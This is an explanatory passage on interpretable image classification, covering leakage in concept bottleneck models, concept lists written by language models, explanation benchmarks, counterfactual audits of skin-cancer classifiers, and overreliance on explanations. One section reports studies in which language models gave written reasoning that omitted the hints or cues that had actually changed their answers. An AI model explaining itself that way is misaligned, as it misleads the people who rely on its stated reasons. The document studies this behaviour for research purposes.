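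Corrections worked less well when $f$ was a simple weighted sum, as in the melanoma example, than when it was a small network, and the researchers could not explain why. Corrections also made one model slightly worse. This was a joint model for X-rays with a $\lambda$ of only 0.01, which gave the grade far more weight than the concepts. Its $f$ had learned to use scores that no longer quite matched the concepts they were named after, so it predicted the grade less accurately when given the true values.

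### How a score can reveal more than its name says

Information about the label that concept scores carry beyond what the concept names say is called leakage. An extreme case shows how it can arise. Imagine a collection in which ragged borders are equally common in melanomas and benign moles, so that the border says nothing about the diagnosis. A joint model has "irregular border" as its only concept, and its $f$ is a small network. After training, it produces these scores:

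| Lesion | Score for "irregular border" | Rounded to yes or no | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with a ragged border | 0.95 | Yes | Melanoma |
| Benign mole with a ragged border | 0.85 | Yes | Benign |
| Melanoma with a smooth border | 0.15 | No | Melanoma |
| Benign mole with a smooth border | 0.05 | No | Benign |

Anyone who checks will find both the concept and the label correct for every lesion. But the stated reason can't be the real one, because the border doesn't distinguish the two diagnoses. The first part of the model has detected melanoma from some other feature and added 0.1 to the border score to signal it. Joint training encourages this because the extra 0.1 makes every label correct and barely reduces concept accuracy.

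Corrections then become dangerous. Suppose a dermatologist agrees that the melanoma's border is smooth and changes the score from 0.15 to 0 to make this definite. The nearest score that $f$ was trained on is 0.05, so the label will probably change to "benign". If it does, the cancer will be missed, even though the model was already right about the border and the diagnosis.

### Experiments that found leakage

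Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that real models leak even when $g$ has never seen the labels. They used handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed all the fours and fives. The correct answer for both concepts was therefore always no, which gives no information about whether a digit is odd or even. They trained $g$ on the concepts first, then trained $f$ to predict from $g$'s scores whether a digit was odd. $f$ was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

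The scores were useful because some were closer to zero than others. A 3 may look a little more like a 5 than a 0 does, and so get a slightly higher score for "is a 5". Both scores correlated with a picture's position along the direction in which the digit pictures varied most (−0.72 and −0.67). A classifier given only that position could tell odd from even 86% of the time. Meaningless concepts that the researchers had defined at random also captured much of how the pictures varied.

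Leakage was worse when the list of concepts was incomplete. In a second experiment, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Someone who knows only two of the signs can be sure of the label when they match but has to guess when they differ, which gives an AUC of 0.875. The joint model reached 0.999. Its two concept scores also contained information about the third number, which each predicted with an AUC of about 0.75.

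Adding a spare, unnamed unit for the missing concept did not keep extra information out of the named units, because the spare unit did not reliably learn the missing concept and sometimes learned the other two. The researchers also tried concept whitening, which removes correlations between concepts. They could still predict each concept from the units for the others, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

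A concept score can also depend on the wrong part of the picture. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied post-hoc explanation methods to the step from picture to concepts and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the picture. Such methods have their own weaknesses, but the result is plausible because training rewards $g$ for predicting "irregular border" correctly, whether or not it uses the border to do so. The semantic gap may therefore have moved from the label to the concepts.

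### Remedies for leakage

The most direct remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it to $f$. In the melanoma example, this would erase the extra 0.1, and the model would be no more accurate than chance. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data with concepts unrelated to the label. Models with unrounded scores were highly accurate, which was possible only through leakage. Rounding the scores reduced accuracy to nearly 0.5, as expected when the concepts carry no information about the label.

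After rounding, $f$ can no longer distinguish a border that is certainly ragged from one that is only slightly more likely to be ragged than smooth. Rounding also doesn't fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the digits. Eight yes-or-no answers have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code, so a model with 112 attributes has plenty of room to identify species through combinations of answers that don't match the attributes' names.

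Independent training also removes the opportunity for leakage. Because $f$ is trained only on people's concept labels, it never learns to treat 0.15 and 0.05 as meaning different things. In Koh and colleagues' bird test, the independent model's error rate was four percentage points higher than the joint model's. Some of the joint model's advantage may have come from leakage, in which case the independent model's stated reasons explained its predictions more faithfully, despite its lower accuracy.

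Mahinpei and colleagues suggest training concepts to share as little information as possible, but only if the concepts are independent in reality. Ragged borders and uneven colour are not independent, since melanomas tend to have both. Mahinpei and colleagues also suggest using leakage as a warning. If a model does much better with unrounded concept scores than with rounded ones, its list of concepts probably lacks something important, which an expert could help to find.

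Later researchers have looked for ways to measure leakage and to detect it while a model is in use, according to *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* (2025). In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) propose two measures based on information theory, one for leakage between the concepts and the label and one for leakage between concepts. The melanoma example illustrates the idea behind the first. If half the lesions are melanomas, knowing whether the border is ragged gives zero bits of information about the diagnosis, while knowing the model's score for the border gives one bit, which is enough to determine the diagnosis and is all leakage. This calculation needs reliable concept labels to compare with the scores, and many newer models have none.

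### Concepts written by language models

Labelling thousands of pictures for a hundred concepts is expensive. Two methods from 2023, LaBo and the label-free concept bottleneck model, avoid this labelling by using a language model to list what characterises each class. CLIP or a similar network then scores how well each description fits a picture, and a weighted sum of these scores determines the predicted class.

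A language model writes what people say about a thing, and a photograph cannot always show it. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, note that the model's concept lists often include the taste of a food or the behaviour of a bird. CLIP still scores every photograph for "tastes sweet". The score may well be high for strawberries, because captions and recipes mention the two together, and it may help the classifier recognise them. But "tastes sweet" is then little more than another name for "strawberry", and nobody can check it by looking at the picture.

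Gong and colleagues therefore start from the pictures. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns in CLIP's features, and a multimodal model, which can read both pictures and text, describes the photographs that show each pattern most strongly. A language model condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts and discards those that are not visible, don't help to distinguish the classes, or describe the background. The program then approximates the feature vector of each picture, $I$, by a weighted sum of a few concept vectors:

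$$I \approx \sum_j w_j c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is CLIP's vector for the text of concept $j$, and most of the weights $w_j$ are zero. The program discards whatever the sum does not reproduce and computes the label from the sum alone.

The method averaged 87.0% accuracy over 11 collections, compared with 85.7% for LaBo and 87.4% for a classifier that used CLIP's features directly. On HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images, it scored 81.4%, the same as LaBo and nearly two points below the direct classifier. Gong and colleagues suspect that general-purpose models lack the vocabulary to describe skin tumours.

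The small loss of accuracy is little evidence that the names are right. The program chooses concepts that reproduce CLIP's features as closely as possible, and a close copy will support nearly the same predictions whatever the concepts are called. Suppose, for example, that the vector for "black plumage" is (1, 0), for "orange beak" (0, 1) and for "long tail" (0.6, 0.8). A black bird with an orange beak and a short tail has the vector (3, 4), which is three parts black plumage and four parts orange beak, but also exactly five parts long tail. A method designed to use fewer concepts will choose "long tail", even though the bird's tail is short, and the classifier will lose no accuracy. Gong and colleagues exclude exact overlaps like this one by requiring each new concept to be independent of those already chosen, but near matches remain possible.

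In a user study, 39 volunteers rated explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the concepts were visible, described the picture, and had a causal link to the label. The full method got better ratings than both a version without the filtering step and concepts written by a language model without access to the pictures. The photographs showed everyday objects, food, actions, birds and flowers, so most volunteers could judge the concepts, but none could judge whether the classifier had used them.

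Some of the published explanations would not help an expert much. One reason for "passion flower" is "unique corona structures of Passiflora genus", which repeats the label in Latin. When the classifier correctly labelled a photograph as a benign mole, the main reasons included a mix of brown, black and grey colours and a "notched and irregular shape". Both are warning signs of melanoma in the ABCDE rule, so they would give a dermatologist more reason to doubt the label than to trust it.

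Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, tackle explanations that contradict themselves, such as one that describes a cat partly as a vehicle. Their method arranges concepts in a tree and requires each explanation to follow one path from the root. It describes a cat as "animal", plus whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals, plus whatever distinguishes cats from other mammals:

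$$a_{\text{cat}} = a_{\text{animal}} + (a_{\text{mammal}} - a_{\text{animal}}) + (a_{\text{cat}} - a_{\text{mammal}})$$

Once the path has gone through "animal", it can't include "vehicle". Nguyen and colleagues report that their method recovers the right concepts more often than earlier sparse methods, with competitive accuracy. They also report that it is the most accurate of the interpretable methods they tested when there are few training pictures. The explanations are more consistent but may not be easier to check, because the last step stands for everything that makes a cat different from other mammals. An expert would want to know whether the model relied on the muzzle, the ears or the sofa the cat was lying on.

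### Rating the explanations

These models use different lists of concepts, so they can't be compared by how many concepts they get right. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the explanations directly. Participants, mostly students, saw a picture, its correct class, and two models' predictions, each with the model's most important concepts (up to five). They chose the more useful explanation or called the two equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of 900 comparisons, which covered birds, everyday objects and scenes.

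All three agreed in only 31% of the comparisons. Two of the three agreed in another 56%, and there was no majority in 12%. Evidently, people find it hard to recognise a useful explanation, or they want different things from one.

To rate further models without new participants, Karadag and colleagues used five multimodal models as judges, each scoring every explanation from 1 to 9. They summed the five scores and rescaled the total to between 0 and 1, so scores of 7, 7, 6, 8 and 7 give 0.75. Where people had a clear preference, the totals matched it 71% of the time, rising to 83% for pictures on which the participants had been unanimous, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had also tried showing the judges two explanations at once, but swapping the order of the explanations changed between 17% and 33% of the answers, depending on the judge.

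The benchmark ranks five kinds of concept bottleneck model on images of birds and everyday objects. LF-CBM is the label-free model, VLG-CBM ties its concepts to regions of the image, and CaBM captions the image and classifies the caption.

| | Birds: explanation score | Birds: accuracy | Objects: explanation score | Objects: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 0.71 | 76.9% | 0.74 | 75.1% |
| VLG-CBM | 0.59 | 75.8% | 0.55 | 73.2% |
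| CBM-Suite | 0.49 | 86.7% | 0.55 | 81.6% |
| LF-CBM | 0.49 | 74.3% | 0.50 | 72.0% |
| V2C-CBM | 0.31 | 83.0% | 0.37 | 84.1% |

V2C-CBM was the most accurate model on everyday objects but had the worst explanations on both collections, so a developer who chooses a model for its accuracy could easily get poor explanations. CaBM's first place in the table is less certain than it looks. The human study covered three models and CaBM was not one of them, so nobody has checked whether people would agree with the judges about it. Some of CaBM's developers also created the benchmark.

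The scores measure plausibility. The participants and judges knew nothing about a model's calculations beyond the concepts and weights they were shown, and the judges were asked whether the weights seemed plausible. A model with severe leakage could score highly as long as its concepts suited the picture. Karadag and colleagues acknowledge that a top ranking does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

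### Reasons that a model writes in sentences

A multimodal model can classify a picture and produce an explanation of the classification in ordinary language. It turns the picture and the user's question into vectors, then writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. Each new piece depends on the picture, the question and the text already written.

A model's explanation can influence its label only if the model writes the explanation first. If it writes "melanoma" and then "because the border is ragged", the label was chosen before the explanation existed. When the explanation comes first, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning, the model can still use the picture directly. Koh and colleagues discuss the same arrangement for concept models and call the direct route a side channel. It helps when the list of concepts is incomplete, but nobody can then be sure that the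 label depends on the concepts.

In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether having to give reasons affects a model's accuracy. They showed four multimodal models one or five labelled examples of each of two to four classes, then a new picture to classify. The pictures showed flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. The models answered in five formats, ranging from a label alone to a small proof in description logic, a formal language for definitions. For a Siamese cat, the proof would define the breed by features such as dark ears, list the features of the new picture, and derive the label from the definition and the list.

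| What the model had to write | Average accuracy | Accuracy of Qwen3 VL 8B | Average accuracy of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 93.8% | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| Explanation in sentences | 93.6% | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| List of visible features | 93.1% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| Features and if-then rules | 92.3% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Proof in description logic | 90.1% | 83.0% | 92.5% |

The researchers conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone, and average scores fell at every step. But most of the drop comes from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, when it writes proofs. The other three models lost less than a percentage point on average between the bare label and the proof, and Llama 4 Scout even improved on textures, from 76.4% to 86.1%. Explanations in ordinary sentences, the kind a doctor would want, barely lowered scores. These results are better evidence that some models struggle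 with an unfamiliar formal language than that giving reasons interferes with image recognition.

Another language model rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Ordinary explanations scored 4.84 for logical coherence but only 3.69 for naming features that distinguish the chosen class from the alternatives. The if-then rules scored highest on distinguishing features, at 3.91, and the proofs scored lowest, at 3.10. The proofs also scored only 2.97 for coherence, which formal logic should provide. Apparently, some models had learned the form of a proof but could not support it with evidence from the picture.

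Naming distinguishing features was also the quality most consistently associated with a correct label, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.35. These correlations are modest, which may limit the use of the ratings for spotting wrong labels. The judge also had access to the picture and the list of possible classes, so it may have given some explanations low ratings because it detected that the label was wrong. A good rating did not guarantee that the explanation was true. The researchers mention a model that identified a flower correctly but gave the wrong number of petals.

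### Whether written reasons are faithful

A botanist can check whether a model's explanation describes a flower correctly, for example by counting the petals, but she can't tell from the flower whether the explanation had anything to do with the label the model chose. Researchers have developed two main tests for this, at first for text-only models.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tests whether a language model's answer depends on its stated reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then letting the model finish. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that part of the reasoning. How often the answer stayed the same varied greatly from task to task. Correcting a concept in a bottleneck model is the same test, but the design of a bottleneck model guarantees that the label depends on the concept scores,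 whereas a language model's answer need not depend on the reasoning it writes.

The other test gives a model a bad reason for choosing an answer and checks whether its explanation mentions that reason when it affects the choice. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed models a series of multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often for new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested newer models that reason at length before they answer, using questions that contained hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

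The results for images are similar. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) planted misleading cues in either the text or the image. The models rarely mentioned subtle cues in the image, even when these had affected their answers, and mentioned explicit cues in the text more often. For example, a model that had learned to rely on a letter in the corner of a chest X-ray could write a paragraph about cloudy lungs, and a radiologist might find every sentence true of the X-ray even though the paragraph left out the letter.

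## Testing a reason by changing the image

A radiologist who suspects that a model relies on a letter in the corner of an X-ray can cover the letter and run the model again. This test doesn't depend on any reasons the model has written. When she doesn't know what to cover, a program can search for a counterfactual image, which is a version of an image changed just enough to change the classifier's prediction. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) describe such images as especially promising for medicine, where the important information is often a texture or a structure and not just a location.

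### The smallest change that alters a prediction

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph $x$ a melanoma score $f(x)$ above 0.5. Its counterfactual is the most similar picture that would not get the label "melanoma":

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \le 0.5$$

Here $d$ measures how different two pictures are, for example by adding up the squared differences between their pixel values. Programs often replace the condition with a penalty and minimise

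$$(f(x') - t)^2 + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

where $t$ is a target score, such as 0.1, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the new picture closer to the original.

If the program can change any pixel, the result is usually useless to a doctor, because the smallest change that alters the label is spread thinly over the whole picture. The invented lesion classifier scored melanoma 2.4 higher than benign mole. Suppose that raising one pixel value from 0 to its maximum of 255 would change this margin by only 0.005 on average, so that a single step of 1 would change it by about 0.00002. The picture has 150,528 values, and if the program moves each of them one step in whichever direction lowers the margin, the margin falls by 150,528 × 0.005 / 255, or about 2.95. The label becomes "benign mole", but the two photographs look identical, and the difference between them looks like noise when amplified enough to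 be visible.

This correctly shows what would change the prediction. As Ilyas and colleagues argued, classifiers may use patterns that people can't see. But a dermatologist can't compare the noise with anything she knows about melanoma. Programs that make counterfactuals for people therefore allow only changes that resemble the differences between real photographs. As a result, their counterfactuals leave out any invisible pattern the classifier uses.

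### Keeping the altered image realistic

*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examines five skin-cancer classifiers using generative models. A generative model is a network that produces new pictures resembling its training pictures.

The preprint of the audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, explains how the team trained the generator. It receives a photograph and a target score, and has to meet three requirements:

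- Realism: a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell generated pictures from real ones, and the generator has to fool it.
- Effect: the classifier has to give the new picture roughly the target score.
- Similarity: if the generator changes a picture to another score and then back to its original score, the result has to resemble the original.

Training reduces a weighted sum of the three errors:

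$$L = L_{\text{realism}} + L_{\text{effect}} + 3\,L_{\text{similarity}}$$

The team adapted a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, whose recommended weight for the last term is 100. They lowered it to 3 so that people could see the differences. The counterfactuals therefore probably change the image more than necessary, so they don't show exactly how much darker a lesion must be to get a different label.

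The team also corrected a fault in the earlier method, whose discriminator compared each generated picture with real pictures that had received the same score. Suppose photographs with high melanoma scores often contain a ruler, but rulers don't affect the classifier's score. The generator could fool that discriminator by adding rulers to its malignant pictures, and a dermatologist would wrongly conclude that rulers mattered. In the audit, the discriminator compared generated pictures with real pictures of every score, so adding a ruler no longer helped the generator fool it.

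More recent work often uses diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step. According to *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (2026), letting the classifier guide these steps can produce realistic counterfactuals without adversarial noise. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), ophthalmologists could hardly tell such images of the retina from real ones. This is good evidence that the images are realistic, but a realistic image can still mislead people about what the classifier responded to.

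### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

The five classifiers in the dermatology audit were:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier
- ModelDerm, an academic classifier from 2018, a later version of which has approval for use in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two phone apps
- a smaller imitation of the classifier that won a 2020 melanoma competition

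The task was to distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions that resemble them. The team used 889 ordinary photographs and 20,260 dermoscopic ones, which are taken through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. They trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and kind of photograph, and each took between a week and a month to train.

For every photograph, the generator made one version that the classifier scored as more benign and one that it scored as more malignant. Dermatologists compared these two versions with each other, because any flaw the generator adds to every picture would appear in both. The team discarded pairs that did not get opposite labels or that contained visible flaws. For each classifier, they kept pairs made from the same 92 ordinary and 100 dermoscopic photographs, for a total of 960 pairs.

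Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, examined the pairs independently and in random order, without knowing which version the classifier had classified as malignant. For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and listed the differences. They used their own words until each had examined 100 pairs. The team then turned their descriptions into a list of standard terms, to which the dermatologists could still add. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full set would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

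| Difference between the versions | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant for all five, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic photographs | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Yes |
| Atypical pigment network | More malignant for three classifiers on dermoscopic photographs | Yes |
| Blue-white veil | More malignant, mainly for the competition classifier | Yes |
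| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier | Not in diagnostic guidelines, but may indicate sun damage |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign in dermoscopic photographs, sometimes more malignant in ordinary ones | No established use |
| Net-like texture of the surrounding skin | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No established use |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier | No established use |
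| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in ordinary photographs | No established use |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and appeared in most pairs. The classifiers therefore used some of the same signs as dermatologists, but they also responded to the skin around the lesion, often in opposite ways.

Not all of these responses are clearly mistakes. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a dissertation that includes a revised account of the audit, notes that hair may indicate where on the body a lesion is, and that skin texture may also reflect age or sun exposure. Roxana Daneshjou, a senior member of the team, suggested a less favourable explanation for the response to hair in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024). A classifier's training pictures might have included many melanomas on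 hairy skin. That would fit the ordinary photographs in which hair made a lesion look more malignant to a classifier, but not the more common opposite effect in dermoscopic images. The response to a pink tint is much harder to defend, since the tint often covered the whole picture and probably came from the lighting or the camera.

The counterfactuals also suggested reasons for individual mistakes. Scanoma labelled one benign lesion as melanoma because of its dark colour and atypical pigment network. The dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy too. ModelDerm missed a melanoma but classified it as malignant when the image was altered to show a lighter lesion, more redness and less hair. A dermatologist would not normally expect a lighter lesion to be more dangerous.

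Scanoma's predictions best matched the dermatologists' judgments of which version looked malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate, so responding to the same signs as a doctor evidently doesn't make a classifier the most accurate. None of the five classifiers did well on a third collection of 282 photographs, which included more varied skin tones and rarer conditions.

### Evidence that a property has an effect

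To check their conclusions about the pink tint, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic photographs with a formula instead of a generator. Making the photographs pinker lowered DeepDerm's malignancy scores, by as much as 0.17 on average, and raised Scanoma's. These directions matched the dermatologists' notes, which is convincing because a colour formula can't introduce the generator's errors. But the check confirms only one finding, because the team had no reliable way to add a pigment network, for example, without also changing something else.

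A heatmap would probably have missed the tint, because it shows which regions contributed more than others, and a tint affects every region. The team expects heatmaps to miss most of the properties in their table, because those properties overlap or spread across the picture. A TCAV score is about a named property, but it measures the effect of a very small step in the network's features, while an altered photograph shows how the prediction responds to a visible change in the input. Correcting a concept in a bottleneck model is also an intervention, but altering the picture works on classifiers without a concept layer.

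Changing a feature in an image tests its effect on the classifier, not on the patient. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) found that eye makeup in photographs of the outer eye was associated with predictions of low haemoglobin. Makeup doesn't cause anaemia. The association probably arises because women are more likely than men both to wear makeup and to have low haemoglobin.

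### Changing one property at a time

A pair of counterfactuals can differ in several ways at once. Suppose the malignant version of a mole is darker and less hairy than the benign version, and scores 0.9 instead of 0.2. The darker colour might account for the entire difference in score. To find out, someone would need one version that changes only the colour and another that changes only the hair. The dermatology audit did not measure how such properties combine.

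Lang and colleagues used a generator called StylEx that separates the changes. It describes each picture by a list of numbers, many of which control a single visible property. A program raises and lowers one number at a time, generates the new pictures and records the classifier's predictions. It then ranks the numbers by how often they change the prediction by more than 0.15, and drops any that push the prediction in opposite directions in different pictures, because these tend to produce unrealistic pictures. This filter could also remove a real property that is evidence for a disease in some patients and against it in others.

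The researchers tested eight classifiers, for tasks such as detecting cataracts in photographs of the eye and abnormalities in chest X-rays. A panel of engineers, social scientists and medical specialists discussed what each change to an image showed and why it might affect the prediction. Some changes were familiar medical signs, such as an enlarged heart. Others came from how the image was taken, such as underexposure in an X-ray, which made a prediction of "abnormal" more likely. The panel included social scientists because a doctor might give a biological explanation for a difference that comes from people's living conditions or access to care. The researchers present the panel's interpretations as hypotheses for further study.

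### DiffEx: starting from a list of names

In both medical studies, people had to work out what had changed after a generator had changed it. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, reverse this order. Their method, DiffEx, starts with named properties and tests each one. It has four steps:

1. A vision-language model looks at a few sample pictures and writes a hierarchy of properties. For faces, "mouth features" might include "beard", which includes "goatee" and "Balbo beard".
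2. An image editor based on a diffusion model adds a property $s$ to each of $N$ pictures. If $x_i$ is the original picture, $g(x_i, s)$ is the edited one.
3. The classifier $C$ scores the edited pictures, and the program averages the results:

$$f(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C\big(g(x_i, s)\big)$$

4. The program keeps the best few general properties and tests their subtypes. It keeps a subtype only if it scores higher than the general property, and continues down the hierarchy.

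In this invented example, a program searches for properties that raise the age a classifier predicts for a face. It keeps at most two general properties, each with a score of at least 0.5.

| Property added | Average score for "older" | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Facial hair | 0.62 | Keep |
| Glasses | 0.58 | Keep |
| Hat | 0.41 | Drop |
| Facial hair: full beard | 0.60 | Drop |
| Facial hair: Balbo beard | 0.71 | Keep |
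| Glasses: thick frames | 0.66 | Keep |

This saves a lot of editing, but it can miss things. Because the program dropped hats, it never tests a flat cap, even if a flat cap would have scored 0.8.

To compare properties by the size of their effect, Kazimi and colleagues describe a measure taken from StylEx, the average absolute change in the classifier's score for a class:

$$I(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| C\big(g(x_i, s)\big) - C(x_i) \right|$$

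Here $C$ is the score before the softmax. The formula ignores the direction of each change, so a property that raises the score by 2 in half the pictures and lowers it by 2 in the rest has the same influence as one that always raises it by 2. To distinguish the two, a user would also need to know the directions.

DiffEx needs no new generator for each classifier, and it can edit whole scenes as well as single objects. Adding a tractor made one classifier more likely to label a place rural, and adding a collar made an animal more likely to be labelled a dog. The researchers suggest that more dogs than cats wore collars in the training pictures. DiffEx can also test combinations of edits. Changing a person's lip colour or eye makeup alone barely affected an age classifier's prediction, but changing both shifted it strongly towards young.

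The evidence that people understand these explanations better is weaker than the scores suggest. Thirty-five participants saw edited pictures of birds and chose which of four properties explained the edit. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM heatmaps. But DiffEx also showed them the name of the property, so the test mostly measured whether they could match a name they had just read. The StylEx result is more informative because participants did much better than the 25% expected from guessing without seeing a name.

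### When an edit misleads

An editor may change more than its user asked for. In another test, 50 people rated whether DiffEx's edits left everything else alone. The average was 3.16 out of 5 for birds and 3.20 for faces, low enough to suggest unintended changes. If the editor's training pictures also showed collars more often on dogs than on cats, adding a collar to a cat might make its face slightly more like a dog's. The classifier might then respond to the change in the face, and the user would wrongly attribute that response to the collar.

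The dermatology audit had the same difficulty with darker surrounding skin, which could represent a darker skin tone or poor lighting. The generator did not separate the two. The preprint claimed that the method had uncovered a bias against dark skin, but DeGrave's later dissertation is more cautious. The team had tried to separate the two explanations by changing the brightness of photographs, but the results depended on how they changed it. Either explanation would be a concern, including lighting, because cameras often expose light skin better than dark skin.

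Generators like the one in the audit also have trouble with large changes of shape, so they may rarely make a lesion bigger even if the classifier relies heavily on size. The absence of a property from the table is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers ignored it. *Neuro-Geometric Graph Transformers with Differentiable Radiographic Geometry for Spinal X-Ray Image Analysis* (2026) describes a generator that controls shape directly, by altering the geometry of vertebrae and discs, and reports that a classifier's disease scores rose with the severity of the abnormality. This method tests only the classifier's response to geometry that the developers chose to vary, so it would not reveal an unexpected shortcut.

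Even with a perfect generator, experts would still have to notice and name the changes. The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether a property mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. The preprint attributes one of Scanoma's mistakes to a lack of "skin grooves or reticulation", while the dissertation mentions only reticulation. Other experts might have categorized the changes differently or missed a subtle change that had a large effect on the score. Because subtle changes can have large effects, a property that appears in 40% of pairs doesn't necessarily have twice the effect of one that appears in 20%.

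DeGrave describes the method as a way to audit a classifier, not to help a doctor with one patient. In the terms used for expert verification, the audit helps verify the model. DeGrave says using counterfactuals to verify individual predictions would need further study. DiffEx's averages over many pictures have the same limitation.

### Why one label and not another

People who ask for a reason usually have an alternative in mind. Philosophers and psychologists write such questions as "Why P rather than Q?" and call the answer a contrastive explanation. For example, a person asked why an object is a teapot rather than a vase might just say that it has a spout, which rules out a vase without explaining everything that makes the object a teapot.

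The answer can change completely with the alternative. Suppose the lesion classifier has a third class, seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, with weights of 1.1, 0.2 and −0.9. For the lesion with feature values of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, the contributions to melanoma's lead are:

| | Melanoma rather than benign mole | Melanoma rather than keratosis |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Feature 2 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
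| Feature 3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Total lead | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Feature 1 is the main reason the classifier didn't choose benign mole, but it hardly helps to rule out keratosis. An explanation that named feature 1 would mislead a doctor who wanted to know why the classifier didn't choose keratosis.

*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) presents a method for answering such questions and tests it on teapots and vases. For a picture of a teapot, a program finds the correctly classified picture of a vase with the most similar feature vector. It uses concept relevance propagation to rank the units that contributed to each prediction, then removes those the two pictures share. The explanation is that the model chose "teapot" because the picture contains the units found only in the teapot and lacks those found only in the vase.

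These explanations are much longer than "it has a spout". A typical explanation listed about 17 units when the researchers used only those responsible for the strongest quarter of the total relevance, and about 100 when they used those responsible for the weakest quarter. Naming the units is optional, so a user might get a list of numbered patterns. The researchers also rotated the pictures or added noise to test whether the explanations stayed the same length, with mixed results. Length is a lenient test, since an explanation could still list 17 units after every one of them had changed.

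A contrastive explanation of this kind compares two real pictures without changing either. A unit found only in the teapot picture may have raised the scores for both labels equally, in which case it didn't affect the choice between them. A counterfactual image can test this. If the program removes the spout and the label changes to "vase", the spout affected the choice.

If a classifier has only two classes, any change of label leads to the alternative the user had in mind, but if it has hundreds, the program also needs that alternative as an input. A birdwatcher who asks why a bird is a Bell's vireo and not a gray vireo would learn little from a counterfactual that changed the label to a warbler.

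## Whether explanations help people catch wrong predictions

Developers add explanations to help people decide which predictions to accept. The direct test is to show people a mixture of right and wrong predictions, with and without explanations, and count how many of each kind they accept. Few studies do exactly this. More often, researchers ask people how much they trust a system, test whether they can guess its answers, or report the average accuracy of people's diagnoses. All of these measures can improve even when people catch fewer wrong predictions.

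### Two rates instead of one

Call the share of right predictions that people accept $a$, and the share of wrong predictions that they accept $w$. Overreliance means a high $w$. Suppose a classifier has two labels, so that rejecting one means choosing the other, and is right in a share $p$ of cases. The accuracy of people's final answers is then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-w)$$

When the classifier is good, $p$ is close to 1 and the second term hardly matters. In an invented example, doctors check 1,000 photographs of moles, 900 of which the classifier labelled correctly.

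| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 900) | 720 | 810 |
| Wrong predictions rejected (of 100) | 60 | 30 |
| Correct final diagnoses | 780 | 840 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 40 | 70 |

With explanations, the doctors' accuracy rises from 78% to 84%, but they also accept 70 wrong predictions instead of 40. A doctor who accepted every prediction would be 90% accurate, so average accuracy can rise when people check less. The gain also depends on the classifier's accuracy. At a hospital where the classifier is right only 60% of the time, the same habits give the doctors an accuracy of 72% without explanations and 66% with them.

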